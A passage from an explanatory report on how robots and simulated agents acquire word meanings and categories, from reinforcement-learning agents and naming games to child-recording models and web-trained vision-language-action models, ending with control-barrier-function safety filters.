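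Here s is the current state, r is the reward at each later step, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. With λ = 0.99, a reward of 1 delayed by 60 steps is worth 0.99⁶⁰, or about 0.55. Training makes a movement more likely in similar situations if it leads to more reward than estimated, and less likely if it leads to less. Before training, nothing in the network connects "pencil" to any colour, shape or movement.

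The agent learned nothing from reward alone, even after millions of episodes. Hermann and colleagues attribute this to how rarely a reward arrives compared with the constant stream of images. They therefore trained the network on four extra tasks at the same time: predicting the next image from the current image and movement, predicting the instruction from the current image, predicting rewards, and re-estimating future reward on stored experience. The agent learned fastest with all four, on a vocabulary of 59 words for shapes, colours, patterns, relative sizes and relative shades.

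The second task provides some of the help a teacher would, because it links the instruction to what the agent sees whenever the target is in view, even if the agent then walks to the wrong object. The published learning curves average the best five of 16 runs with different settings, so they show how a well-tuned agent learns rather than a typical one.

The agent needed a curriculum, a series of increasingly difficult lessons, to learn harder tasks. To fetch an object from a room with a particular floor colour, it had to pass four lessons, each with a more complex layout or more objects and words than the last. Only an agent that had solved one lesson could solve the next.

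### What the agent worked out for itself

The agent learned to combine words. Its world had 40 shapes and 13 colours, which make 520 pairs such as "blue ladder". Hermann and colleagues trained it on single words and about 90% of the pairs, then tested it on the rest. An agent that knew "red" and "mug" could pick out a red mug when first asked for one. The other object in the room also came from a withheld pair, so the agent could not succeed just by avoiding pairs it had seen in training.

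It could do the same after hearing only pairs and never a colour or shape word alone. With no designer-written rules for this or for comparisons, it had to work out which part of "blue ladder" referred to the colour. It also applied "larger" and "smaller" almost perfectly to shapes for which it had never heard those words. With "lighter" and "darker", it did better than chance on new colours but made mistakes.

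Knowing some words also made others easier to learn, which is bootstrapping in the sense Alberts uses. An agent that already knew "ball" and "tv" learned 20 new shape words much faster than one starting from scratch. Much of that advantage came from having learned to look around, move towards things and tell objects from walls. But in a follow-up, *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* (Hill, Clark and colleagues, 2017), an agent that knew 20 words learned new ones faster than an agent that knew two, although both could already see and move.

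### How much the designers still chose

Hermann and colleagues conclude that their agent learned "with no pre-programming or hard-coded knowledge". That is true of word meanings, but the designers had fixed many other things.

| What the designers chose | How it shaped the learning |
|---|---|
| 40 shapes, 13 colours, 9 patterns, 3 shades and 3 sizes | Every object was one of 42,120 combinations |
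| Words as numbered entries in a dictionary | The agent did not have to find words in speech, as CELL did |
| Instructions that picked out a target among the objects present | Each episode ruled out many wrong meanings |
| A fixed set of movements | The agent could approach things but not wipe them |
| Rewards only for picking up objects | Every instruction was a request to select something |
| Rewards balanced so that random choices earned about zero | The agent could not do well by ignoring the words |
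| The extra prediction tasks and the order of lessons | Without them, the agent learned slowly or not at all |

The list of colours resembles the tabletop robot's, but it is part of the simulated world, not the agent's vision. If the designers had added teal objects and a dictionary entry for "teal", the agent could probably have learned the word by the same method. The agent's set of movements limits it more strictly. Hermann and colleagues trained one agent on three tasks to show that it could learn words for actions as well as objects, but all three tasks end with picking something up.

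Training could run for up to 640 million time steps, spread over 32 copies of the simulation. A single physical robot taking ten steps a second would need about two years of uninterrupted practice to collect that much data, and somebody would have to rearrange the objects after every episode.

During that practice, little besides the walls of the simulated room limited the agent's behaviour. The agent was penalised for choosing the wrong object, but its route did not affect the reward. In the version by Hill and colleagues, the agent selects an object by bumping into it, so training rewards collisions with the right objects. This is harmless in a simulator, but a robot that did the same in a kitchen could break the teal mug when asked for it.

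### A bias that nobody chose

Hill and colleagues also tested whether their agent had a shape bias like the one in young children. It could learn an invented word, "dax", from black pencils and then, when told "dax", choose between a blue pencil and a black fork. Choosing the pencil shows a preference for shape, and choosing the fork a preference for colour. Neither blue things nor forks had appeared in training.

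Whether the agent chose by colour or shape depended on which other words it had learned. It chose by colour after learning eight colour words and no shape words, and by shape after learning 20 shape words and no colour words. An agent that had learned eight words of each kind also preferred colour. Hill and colleagues suggest that colour was easier to learn because the agent receives it directly in the red, green and blue values of each pixel, but has to work out shape from many pixels together.

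So a camera format can act as a prior on the meaning of words. Unlike CELL's restriction to outlines, this prior was only a preference, and enough shape words reversed it. But designers who gave the agent equal numbers of colour and shape words might have expected no preference, and they would have discovered the bias only by running a test like this one. Further training could also have changed the test's result.

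### Robots that agree on their own words

DeepMind's agent had to learn words that people had chosen, whereas the robots in Steels's experiments were given no vocabulary and made up their own. In each round of his guessing game, two robots from a larger population look at the same scene.

1. The speaker picks one object as the topic, without revealing which.
2. It looks for a category that fits the topic and no other object in view. If it has none, it creates one, for example by dividing its scale of brightness more finely.
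3. It says the word with the highest score for that category, or invents a word if it has none.
4. The hearer looks up its own best category for the word and points to the object that fits.
5. If that is the topic, both robots raise the score of the link they used and lower the scores of competing links. If not, they lower the score of the link that failed. The speaker then points to the topic, and the hearer stores the word with a category that fits it.

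Suppose a robot has two words for the same category, each with a score of 0.5, and each successful use of one word raises its score by 0.1 and lowers the other's by 0.1. After five successes with the same word, its score is 1 and the other's is 0. A word that more robots know succeeds more often, so they use it more, and the population tends to settle on it without a vote or a central dictionary.

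A simplified game with one object and no perception shows how long agreement takes. After a success, both robots forget all their other words for the object. Two robots agree after one game, because the speaker invents a word and the hearer stores it. Three robots playing in random pairs need about 5.3 games on average, since the third robot may invent a rival word before it hears the first one. For large populations, the physicist Andrea Baronchelli and others found in 2006 that the number of games grows roughly as the number of robots to the power 1.5, so four times as many robots need about eight times as many games, or twice as many each. Robots that also have to develop matching categories need more games.

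The designers supplied the perceptual channels, the scales on which the robots measured everything, but did not specify the words or the boundaries between categories. In Steels's Talking Heads experiments, which began in the late 1990s, robots used cameras to view coloured shapes on a whiteboard and measured properties such as position, size and brightness. The later colour games used one scale for brightness and two for hue. The robots could divide these scales at any point but could not add new ones. A population with the whiteboard channels might invent a word for "left" or "bright", but it could not invent one for "hollow", however many games it played, because no channel measured that property.

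The game's script limited the robots' behaviour to speaking and pointing, but it did not limit what their words came to mean. Another run could produce different words for different divisions of colour. A person who wanted to give these robots orders would have to learn their language first or join the games and shift the vocabulary towards English.

### Categories from touching and shaking

Steels distinguishes the symbols in a computer program from symbols as people use them, whose meanings a community works out and keeps changing. Taniguchi, Nagai and colleagues (2015) build on this distinction in *Symbol Emergence in Robotics*, arguing that designing a robot's intelligence from the top down would leave it unable to adapt to such changes. They therefore want robots to learn almost everything from their own senses and movements. Their concern is nearly the reverse of Alberts's, since the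 fixed categories that keep a robot predictable also stop it from following how people talk.

In the surveyed work, a robot usually forms categories before it hears any names for them. Nakamura and colleagues developed a robot that picks up an object, turns it in front of its cameras, squeezes it several times and shakes it next to its microphones. The robot converts what it sees, feels and hears into counts of typical patterns, much as a document can be reduced to counts of words. It then uses a statistical method, first developed to sort documents by topic, to find groups of patterns that tend to occur together.

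The method treats each object as a mixture of categories. For each sense m, the probability of observing pattern w is

P(w | object) = Σₖ θₖ φₘ,ₖ(w)

where θₖ is the weight of category k in this object, and φₘ,ₖ(w) is how often that category produces pattern w in that sense. All the senses share the same weights, so the robot can use one sense to predict another. Suppose that, from its appearance alone, the robot gives a new object a weight of 0.8 for a category that rattles 90% of the time and 0.2 for one that rattles 10% of the time. It then expects a rattle with a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 before it has touched the object.

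In this version, somebody still has to choose the number of categories. A later version estimates the number from the data. In the simplest form of the idea, a robot that has already sorted n objects starts with this probability that the next one belongs to a new category:

P(new) = α / (n + α)

With α = 1, the initial probability that an object starts a new category is 10% for the tenth object and 1% for the hundredth. The robot then adjusts this probability according to how well the object fits the existing categories, so an object that fits them poorly enough can still start a new one. The designers' choice of α affects how readily the robot adds categories, but the robot can always add another. The tabletop robot, by contrast, has four fixed colours and assigns no probability to a fifth.

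Taniguchi and colleagues report that these robots sorted household objects much as people did, without being given labels. Other versions formed categories for properties such as soft, hard and green, or placed plastic bottles within a larger category of water containers. People can add words to these categories later by speaking while the robot handles an object, because the method can treat words as another kind of pattern.

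These robots have to handle objects physically to collect their data. In related work by Sinapov and colleagues, a robot performed ten different actions on each of 100 objects to learn 20 categories, and it also needed labels. The handling is also risky. A robot that learns about objects by squeezing and shaking them will do the same to a full glass, so people still have to choose which objects it can safely pick up.

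### A robot that chooses what to look at

In *Unsupervised, Bottom-up Category Discovery for Symbol Grounding with a Curious Robot* (2024), Henry and Kennington let a robot choose what to explore. They used Cozmo, a small toy robot with treads and a camera, in a white arena of about 76 by 51 cm that contained a toy cat and a toy elephant. On each turn, Cozmo rotated by some angle, drove up to 8 cm forwards or backwards, looked at what was in front of it, and returned to the centre.

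Before each movement, the robot predicts what it will see, based on the results of similar movements. After moving, it compares the prediction with the actual view. For each region of possible movements, such as "turn 40° to 70° and drive forwards", it tracks how quickly its predictions are improving. It usually picks its next movement from the region with the fastest improvement, but about 10% of the time it picks at random. It soon chooses movements that leave it facing a blank wall less often, because it already predicts that view well and can't improve much.

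When a region contains more than 30 observations, the robot divides it in two. In the version that worked best, the robot places the boundary so that the views on each side are as similar as possible. The regions that remain at the end are its categories, which have no names. After 300 turns, or about three hours, it had 16.

Henry and Kennington checked whether the categories were distinct enough to name by training a yes/no classifier for each one and testing it on views it had not seen. The classifiers picked the right category in 5 of 16 cases with one pair of vision models and in 6 of 16 with another pair. Random guessing would get about one right. The robot had therefore found some real differences, but in each test about half of the answers were a single category. Henry and Kennington excuse many of the errors because the chosen category looked almost identical to the correct one.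 That is reasonable for judging the classifiers, but it also means the robot had put views that look almost the same into separate categories.

The categories also differed from the meanings of most English words. One was roughly "cat seen from close up", and several others covered the elephant or bare wall. To learn "cat", the robot would have to join several categories under one name. Because each category corresponded to a range of movements, moving the cat halfway through would mix views of the cat and the wall in the same range.

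This robot needed far less experience than DeepMind's agent, partly because it started with much more built in. In the first version, one pretrained network found objects and another, CLIP, described them. CLIP had been trained on captioned web images, so it brought in language that the robot was supposed to do without. The second version replaced both with networks trained without category names, but it needed a brightness threshold tuned to the white arena. Curiosity guided where the robot looked, and the arena and the 8 cm limit restricted the harm it could do. Its reward for better predictions didn't account for safety, so a robot with an arm and the same curiosity might push a glass off a table.

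### Words from one child's recordings

A robot that learns from recordings can avoid the risk of exploring. Sullivan, Mei and colleagues (2021) made the SAYCam collection by recording what infants saw and heard with head-mounted cameras, for about two hours a week over roughly two and a half years. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 61 hours of recordings from one of these children, made between the ages of 6 and 25 months. These recordings, which covered about 1% of the child's waking hours, supplied 600,000 video frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances.

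Like the models that Räsänen reviews, this one has a vision network and a language network, which produce a list of numbers v for each frame and u for each utterance. For a batch of N matching pairs, training lowers the following quantity, along with its mirror image for matching utterances to frames:

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(vᵢ·uᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(vᵢ·uⱼ / τ) ]

The product vᵢ·uⱼ measures how similar frame i is to utterance j, and τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the probabilities. Suppose a frame of a ball has a similarity of 0.3 to "look at the ball", 0.2 to "do you want milk?" and 0.1 to "where's Daddy?". With τ = 0.07, the model gives the correct utterance a probability of 77%, and training raises that probability. The main built-in assumption is that speech tends to be about what is in view. The model is not given a list of objects or concepts that the words might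 refer to.

The researchers then gave the model a word and four images and counted how often it gave the matching image the highest score. They tested 22 concepts using frames from the same child's life and 64 concepts using photographs of single objects against a white background.

| What the model learned from | Child's own surroundings | New photographs |
|---|---|---|
| The child's frames paired with the wrong utterances | 26.7% | 25.6% |
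| The child's recordings, with an untrained vision network | 38.0% | 23.4% |
| The child's recordings | 61.6% | 34.7% |
| 400 million captioned web images (CLIP) | 66.7% | 99.4% |
| Labelled images of the same kind as those in each test | 81.6% | 90.7% |

Chance accuracy was 25%. On familiar scenes, the model came within about five points of CLIP, which had trained on thousands of times as many pairs. On new photographs, it was far behind CLIP, though some of the 64 words, such as "kayak" and "pizza", had occurred only three times in its training data. A little experience was therefore enough for the model to connect words with things in one home, but not to recognise the same kinds of things elsewhere.

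The model also found structure that nobody had specified. It grouped images of stairs under one word but in two clusters, one for wooden stairs indoors and the other for a blue set outdoors. In *Finding Structure in One Child's Linguistic Experience*, Wang, Vong and colleagues (2023) trained networks on the transcripts alone. The networks separated nouns from verbs and animals from clothes. They also placed "milk", "farm" and "cow" close together because the parent had read the child a picture book about a farm.

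Some of what the model learned was wrong in the same way as CELL's "lace". The child's parents mostly said "hand" while the child was playing with sand, so the model linked "hand" to sand. If designers gave a robot this model and the rule "never push anything towards a hand", the robot might avoid pushing things towards sand but still push them towards a person's fingers. The rule would look correct to anyone who read it, and the error would show up only in tests with images.

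### More children, and experience in order

Results from one child might not hold for others. Vong and Lake (2026), in *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning*, repeated the experiment with all three SAYCam children, using software to transcribe about 500 hours of video. They trained separate models for each child and tested them on 41 concepts, using frames from videos held back from training. The best models for the three children scored 51%, 49% and 43%. Models tested on another child's surroundings did worse but still beat chance.

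Using about three and a half times as much data from the first child as in the original study raised the score on the 22 concepts only from 61.6% to 63.2%. Vong and Lake think the number of moments when speech clearly matches what is in view matters more than the total amount of data. By their measure, the first child's recordings contained 9,320 such moments, compared with 3,514 and 3,223 for the other two. The children rank in the same order on this measure as on the scores, but three children are too few to establish the cause.

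These models also learned by going through shuffled recordings many times, which neither a child nor a working robot can do. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on the first child's recordings in their original order. The original method scored 27.5% on the 22 concepts, barely above chance, when it had no memory of earlier scenes, and 36.4% when it could revisit stored examples.

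Their own system, BabyCL, reached 43.4%. It divides the video into events of about three minutes and also learns from frames without speech, by grouping frames from the same event and separating them from frames of other events. Shuffled training with 400 passes still did better, at 57.3%. BabyCL also needs a large memory, because its stores can hold 60% of the video. With stores one-fifth as large, its best score fell from 45.0% to 38.5%, only a point above simple replay. To avoid forgetting words, a household robot that learned this way would have to store much of what it had seen.

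### When speech does not match the view

Other results from 2026 are less encouraging. *EgoBabyVLM* (Lin, Rust and colleagues, 2026) trained two kinds of model on 863 hours of video recorded from the viewpoint of young children, and both performed near chance on a new test. The same kinds of model came close to CLIP when trained on a similar number of captioned photographs. So the designs could learn language from images, but they could not do so from the images and speech in the children's video.

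Lin and colleagues measured how well speech matched the view by using CLIP to score the similarity of each real pair of frame and utterance, then shuffling the pairs and scoring them again. The better the match, the less the two sets of scores overlap. Their measure is the average information, in bits, that a score gives about whether a pair is real or shuffled. It runs from 0, when the two sets are identical, to 1, when they don't overlap. It was 0.916 for captioned photographs, 0.193 for instructional videos and 0.012 for the children's recordings. CLIP may miss connections in shaky video from a child's height, but a newer model trained on video also gave a low figure, 0.059.

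This does not contradict the results from single children, because the tests differ. Vong's 22 concepts were common in one child's life, and the test images came from the same surroundings. Lin's test has about 3,700 trials and covers rare words as well as common ones, including adjectives and eight kinds of sentence. Models like these may learn very little beyond a few dozen everyday nouns in one home.

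Researchers can improve the match by selecting the data. *BabyVLM-V2* trains a larger model from scratch on recordings of the three SAYCam children. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that it beats GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on some of ten tasks adapted from a test for infants, but they also trained it on examples of most of those tasks, which makes the comparison less impressive. An earlier version, *BabyVLM* (2025), added artificial data written to resemble speech to children.

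All of these models avoid the danger of exploration because they only compare images and words or answer questions, so their results are no evidence of how a robot that had learned its words this way would behave. BabyVLM-V2's training data also had a less obvious prior. Wang and colleagues used CLIP and another pretrained network to score how well the speech matched the view, and discarded pairs that scored too low. Nobody gave the new model a list of meanings, but which parts of the children's lives it was trained on depended on associations between words and images that other networks had already learned.

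## Robots trained on web data: priors absorbed from examples

BabyVLM-V2 used web-trained networks only to choose which recordings its model would learn from. A VLA depends on web data much more directly, because its developers take a network already trained on web images and text and train it further to control a robot.

### From captions to motor commands

Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, describe three parts that modern VLAs share. A visual encoder turns each small patch of a camera image into a list of numbers. A language model relates these lists to the instruction, which also becomes lists of numbers. An action decoder turns the result into commands for the robot.

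Training has two main stages. In the first, the encoder and the language model learn from captioned images, web text and video captions. In the second, developers add demonstrations, often recorded while a person steered the robot by remote control, and pair each one with an instruction. Open X-Embodiment, a collection from 21 institutions, contains about a million demonstrations by 22 kinds of robot. The network learns to imitate them by lowering this quantity:

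L(θ) = −E[ Σₜ log π_θ(aₜ | o≤ₜ, l) ]

Here l is the instruction, o≤ₜ is the camera images and joint positions up to time t, and aₜ is the action in the demonstration. π_θ is the probability that the network, with its adjustable numbers θ, assigns to that action, and E is the average over all demonstrations. The quantity is lowest when the network's probabilities match how often the demonstrators chose each action. If people gripped a mug by the handle in 60 of 100 similar demonstrations and by the rim in the other 40, the network learns to grip the handle about 60% of the time.

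Early VLAs wrote each action as a string of tokens, the units of text a language model reads and produces. For example, if the hand can move up to 10 cm either way in one step, designers can divide that range into 256 intervals of about 0.8 mm and give each its own token. The language model can then pick a movement the same way it picks the next word. But it produces the tokens one after another, which is slow for a robot that needs many commands a second.

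Several newer models produce continuous motion by a method called flow matching. During training, the computer mixes a demonstrated motion a with random noise ε:

x = (1 − s) ε + s a

The number s runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the motion itself). The network receives x, s, the images and the instruction, and learns to predict a − ε, the direction from the noise ε to the motion a. To act, it starts from fresh noise and takes a few steps in the direction it predicts. Flow matching avoids a problem with methods that predict a single best motion. If half the demonstrators reached round the left of a mug and half round the right, the average of their motions goes straight through the mug. With flow matching, some random starts lead to a motion round the left and others to a motion round the right.

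### Why "teal mug" no longer needs an entry

Unlike the tabletop robot, a VLA has no fixed list of colours and shapes. Its network learns from web captions to connect words such as "teal" and "mug" with patterns in images before the robot makes its first movement. If the demonstrations then show the robot picking up red mugs and blue bowls on request, the network can learn to move towards whatever in the image fits the words after "pick up". A teal mug that appears in no demonstration may fit its description as well as a red one does, but whether the robot picks it up has to be measured.

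Like a closed-set classifier, a VLA produces an output for any image and instruction. Unless its training included examples of stopping or asking, it will move even when told to "pick up the teal mug" with no mug on the table. Google DeepMind leaves part of this problem to a second model that plans the task and supervises the VLA. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a new test of whether that second model can predict that a task is impossible and ask a person for help when it is uncertain.

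The change from lists to learned representations took about a year. In 2022 SayCan's language model chose from a fixed list of skills. In July 2023 Google announced RT-2, a vision-language model trained on web data and robot demonstrations together to output robot actions directly as tokens. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, compares RT-2's importance for robotics with that of GPT-3 for language models. In 2024 developers released OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on Open X-Embodiment, for anyone to use. In the same year the American start-up Physical Intelligence introduced flow matching for fast, dexterous movement with its model π0.

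### How the robots of 2026 cope with unfamiliar things

Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2, which can control a whole humanoid robot, in July 2026. When asked, the robot walked to a table, picked up a watering can and put it in a green bin on the bottom shelf. DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 in November. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) calls the model the company's most capable vision-language-action model (VLA). DeepMind tested it on more than 200 tasks, and a Chinese trade report, 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), gives success rates for some of them.

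| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Serve pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Close the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Take down a hanging cup and put it on the table | 29% | 75% |
| Untie a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
| Hang up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
| Sweep rubbish into a dustpan with a brush | 0% | 52% |
| Fold trousers | 0% | 40% |

These figures mostly measure dexterity. A network trained on web data can recognize a ribbon bow, but this robot still failed in 30% of its attempts to untie one. The tabletop robot had no movement for wiping, but sweeping into a dustpan, a similar task, now works about half the time.

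DeepMind also tried the model on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed. It succeeded 96% of the time, but DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). The robot had a few weeks of extra training, so the 96% is better evidence of how reliable a VLA can become at one job than of how it handles something new.

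In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) at Physical Intelligence tested their model more directly in unfamiliar surroundings, using four kitchens and two bedrooms absent from its training data. They gave it sequences of three to six instructions, such as tidying things away, opening furniture and cleaning up spills. It did much better than the company's two previous models. Long sequences are hard because even a robot that carries out each instruction correctly 90% of the time would complete all six only 53% of the time.

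The same model followed unusual requests such as "pick up an object I would use to eat soup" more often than its predecessors. It did better still when paired with an image generator that was also trained on web data. The generator takes the current camera views and a short instruction like "open the fridge door" and produces pictures of what the cameras should show a few seconds later. The VLA then generates the movements needed to reach that state. Web data therefore influence the robot through both the meanings of words and the appearance of finished actions.

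In two other tests, π0.7 had to go beyond its demonstrations. It folded a T-shirt with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although it had no demonstrations of those arms doing laundry. It did about as well as skilled human operators did on their first tries with the same arms. It also loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer, a new task for it, while a person talked it through the steps. The researchers can use recordings of such coaching to train a planner that gives the instructions in the person's place.

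Ai and colleagues acknowledge that their training data are so broad that they generally can't measure how new a test instruction is to the robot. An "unseen kitchen" is one from which the robot has no recordings, but its network was probably trained on pictures of thousands of other kitchens. Web training is meant to provide this breadth, but it also means the results are little evidence of how the robot would handle objects and places that hardly ever appear online.

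### What designers still fix

Designers choose a VLA's inputs, just as they chose CELL's. π0.7 receives images from up to four cameras, each reduced to 448 × 448 pixels, with up to six past frames taken a second apart, and the positions of the robot's joints. None of these inputs measures temperature. The network may have learned from text that hobs get hot, but it can't detect whether a hob that isn't glowing is hot now. The proof about identical feature values applies unchanged, however much text the network was trained on.

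The action format can express more than a list of skills, but it still leaves out some distinctions. π0.7 outputs target positions for the joints or the hand, and a simple controller drives the arm towards each target with a force that grows with the remaining distance. The commands don't specify pressure, so to scrub a table instead of wiping it gently, the model would have to aim the hand further below the surface.

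A robot's body is a weaker constraint than it used to be. DeepMind has a version of its model that runs on the robot itself, and can adapt it to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples, even if the new robot has a very different shape and different sensors. But somebody still has to record the examples, and two-fingered grippers can't do everything a humanoid's jointed five-fingered hand can.

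Demonstrations also act as a prior on what the robot does, and this prior sometimes outweighs the instruction. In Physical Intelligence's data, clearing a table always meant putting rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. Ai and colleagues asked the robot to do the reverse. They also asked it to move food from the microwave to the fridge, when the data only showed food going from the fridge to the microwave. Models trained on such one-sided data often repeat the familiar movement whatever the instruction. π0.7 followed the reversed instructions much more often than earlier models, so language can override the habit. But nobody had written the habit down as a rule, and the developers had to design a special test to find out how strong it was.

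Developers now train robots on examples from people as well as from other robots. In August 2026 Dyna Robotics (2026) announced a model pretrained on over a million hours of video recorded from people's own viewpoint, more than 16,000 times the 61 hours from which Vong and colleagues' network learned its words. With such video, developers don't have to steer a robot through every task, but how the robot clears a table then depends on how the people wearing the cameras did it.

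The imitation-learning objective has no term for harm. Training only compares the network's output with recorded actions, without moving the robot. A 2 cm error adds about as much to the loss when the hand is in empty air as when it is next to a full glass. If the robot is careful around glasses, that is because the demonstrators were, and it may not be careful in situations they never encountered.

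### Are the absorbed categories still built in?

By Steels's standard, a VLA is an extreme case of a robot whose meanings come from people, because the captions, instructions and descriptions of robot recordings it is trained on nearly all come ultimately from human writers. π0.7's training also includes web exercises in locating named objects and predicting their attributes. If most of the captions are in English, the robot will probably put the boundary between blue and green where English speakers put it. A VLA therefore fails Taddeo and Floridi's condition, which allows no meaning from outside.

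One could also reasonably answer that nobody built these categories in, since no designer decided that the robot needed "teal" or specified a range of colour values for it. The network learned what the word refers to from many uses of it, as a child does in a community of speakers. Harnad did not object to people designing a system, provided it doesn't need a person to interpret its symbols, and a robot that fetches the right mug meets that condition.

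The two answers concern different stages of training. The robot learns its categories from web data before its demonstrations begin, and those categories then favour some interpretations of the demonstrations over others. This makes them priors, in this report's sense, for everything the robot learns afterwards. They are also much better priors than four colours and three shapes, because they suit the words people use.

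An engineering choice partly determines whether the robot's own experience can correct these absorbed priors. Li and colleagues report that developers usually freeze the visual encoder during robot training, or adjust it only slightly, to preserve what it learned from the web. Web captions rarely mention hairline cracks, so the encoder may represent cracked and intact mugs almost identically. If it does and is then frozen, thousands of demonstrations of throwing away cracked mugs will do little to teach the robot which ones to discard. The absorbed categories then restrict the robot as CELL's outlines did, although no designer chose the restriction.

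### Learning from practice

A robot trained only by imitation does not improve with practice. Jena and colleagues classify RT-2, OpenVLA and π0.5 (Physical Intelligence's model of April 2025) as systems that do not learn from their own experience. If a robot running one of these models drops a mug today, it is just as likely to drop it tomorrow, unless somebody retrains the model.

In November 2025 Physical Intelligence introduced π*0.6, which practises real tasks and uses reinforcement learning to succeed more often and work faster. DeepMind's simulated agent learned its words by the same method. Ai and colleagues then trained π0.7 on recordings of this practice and of other attempts by earlier models, including failures. Because plain imitation would copy the failures too, they labelled each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, and the places where the robot made a mistake.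 People supplied the scores and marked the mistakes.

The 100 recordings of a robot gripping a mug show how the labels help. Imagine that people gave the top score to 50 of the 60 grips by the handle and to only 10 of the 40 by the rim. If the model's input includes "quality 5", the relevant recordings are the 60 with that score, and the share of handle grips rises from 60% to 83%. For some difficult tasks the researchers also exaggerate the effect of the labels. In simplified form, the method multiplies each probability by a power of how much the labels changed it,

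P′(a) ∝ P(a | labels) × [ P(a | labels) / P(a) ]^β

and then rescales the results to add up to 100%. With β = 1.7, one of the values they used, the handle reaches about 97%.

One π0.7 model matched the separate π*0.6 models that had each practised a single job (making espresso, folding laundry or building boxes). It also completed more laundry and more boxes per hour than they did. Removing either the recorded practice or the labels made π0.7 worse at all three jobs.

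A different approach leaves the VLA unchanged and trains other networks to choose among the movements it proposes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedSkills*, had a frozen π0.5 propose five movements at a time in a simulator. Three other networks, trained on the results of movements tried from the same starting position, predicted the outcome of each proposal, and the system carried out the most promising one. Success on 50 tasks rose from 76.28% to 78.64%, which removes about a tenth of the failures. With another base model, on pick-and-place tasks, it rose from 33.94% to 36.83%. The gains are small, and the system can't choose a good movement if the VLA doesn't propose one.

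DeepMind has automated more of the cycle. According to 智东西, its general-purpose model Gemini 4 Argon builds simulated copies of real scenes and generates thousands of variations for the robot to practise in. It also watches videos of failed attempts, suggests what went wrong, and tests fixes in simulation and on real robots.

People still choose the tasks the robots practise, and for π0.7 they also judged the quality of each attempt. Ai and colleagues always ask the model for top quality, no mistakes and a speed that only about the fastest 15% of recorded attempts reached. These settings make sense for folding boxes, but in a kitchen with a child in it they could encourage haste. A rater who looks mainly at the folded shirt might also give five points to an attempt that nearly hit somebody's hand. In the simulator, a programmed test determines whether a task has succeeded, so practice improves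 only what the test covers.

Companies that adapt these models also rely on human judgement. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes the same cycle at several customers. People collect demonstrations, train a model, test it on the robot and use its failures to decide what to record next. One company needed only four days of this to get a robot to smooth the rough edges of parts for its own assembly, but the company still had to notice the failures and choose the remedy.

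### Control without a list to read

Unlike the tabletop robot, a VLA has no list of commands from which designers could delete unwanted ones. It accepts any sentence, and what it has learned about mugs, dropping and everything else is spread across the same billions of parameters. Its movements are just as hard to list. A robot with two six-jointed arms and two grippers needs 14 numbers for each step. π0.7 plans 50 steps at a time, which is one second of motion at its usual rate, so each plan consists of 700 numbers.

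Nobody can check all of a web-trained robot's training data by hand. One person could read every utterance used to train the network that linked "hand" to sand and find the cause, but looking at CLIP's 400 million training images, at one per second without sleeping, would take more than 12 years. Li and colleagues warn that web training exposes VLAs to bias, misinformation and harmful content.

Some newer systems produce text or pictures that people can follow. Google DeepMind (2025) presented Gemini Robotics 1.5 as a model that thinks before it acts and shows the process, and π0.7's planner issues short instructions in plain English. These outputs help people notice when a robot is about to do the wrong thing, such as "pick up the mug" when the user asked for the block. But like SayCan's skill names, the text doesn't determine the movement. Ai and colleagues themselves point out that "open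 the fridge door" doesn't specify how the arm should grasp the handle. It also doesn't specify what the elbow hits on the way.

Developers of a VLA can state far more of the limits they want than the designers of older robots could. The tabletop robot had no category for hands, so its designers could not express the rule "never push anything towards a hand". Web training gives a VLA a good idea of what hands look like, so its developers can state that rule in ordinary words, train the model to follow it and test whether it does. However, they can no longer establish by inspection that the robot will keep to the limits they set.

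Testers have to rely on trials, and they need a great many to estimate the risk of rare accidents. If a robot causes harm in a share p of its tasks, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that p is below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 trials without an accident, which take 1,000 hours at two minutes each. The result holds only for the kinds of homes, objects and instructions they tried, and they have to start again if the model is retrained on its latest practice.

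## Hand-written safety limits around a learned policy

Designers can put a safety limit in a separate program, where retraining the robot does not change it. The learned policy, such as a vision-language-action model (VLA), still generates every proposed movement. A safety filter checks each one against the hand-written limit and replaces any that would break it with the closest movement that wouldn't. This limits the robot's actions without limiting the words it can learn.

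### How a filter slows an arm near a hand

Many of these filters use a control barrier function, a number h that is positive while the robot is safe, zero at the edge of what the designers allow and negative beyond it. If the gripper must stay at least 0.10 m from a person's hand, h can be the distance to the hand minus 0.10 m. In the form given by Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, and with a constant rate α, every movement must satisfy

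dh/dt + αh ≥ 0

Here dh/dt is the rate at which the safety margin grows, so it is negative when the gripper approaches the hand. The designers choose α, which sets how quickly the margin may shrink.

Suppose the hand is still and 0.30 m away, and α is 2 per second. The margin is 0.20 m, so dh/dt must be at least −2 × 0.20 = −0.4 m/s. If the policy commands an approach at 0.6 m/s, the filter reduces the speed to 0.4 m/s. The cap falls to 0.2 m/s at a distance of 0.20 m and to zero at 0.10 m. Even if the arm always moves as fast as the cap allows, its margin after t seconds is 0.20 × exp(−2t) metres, which shrinks but never reaches zero. With α = 5, the arm could keep moving at 0.6 m/s until it was 0.22 m from the hand, but would then have to brake harder.

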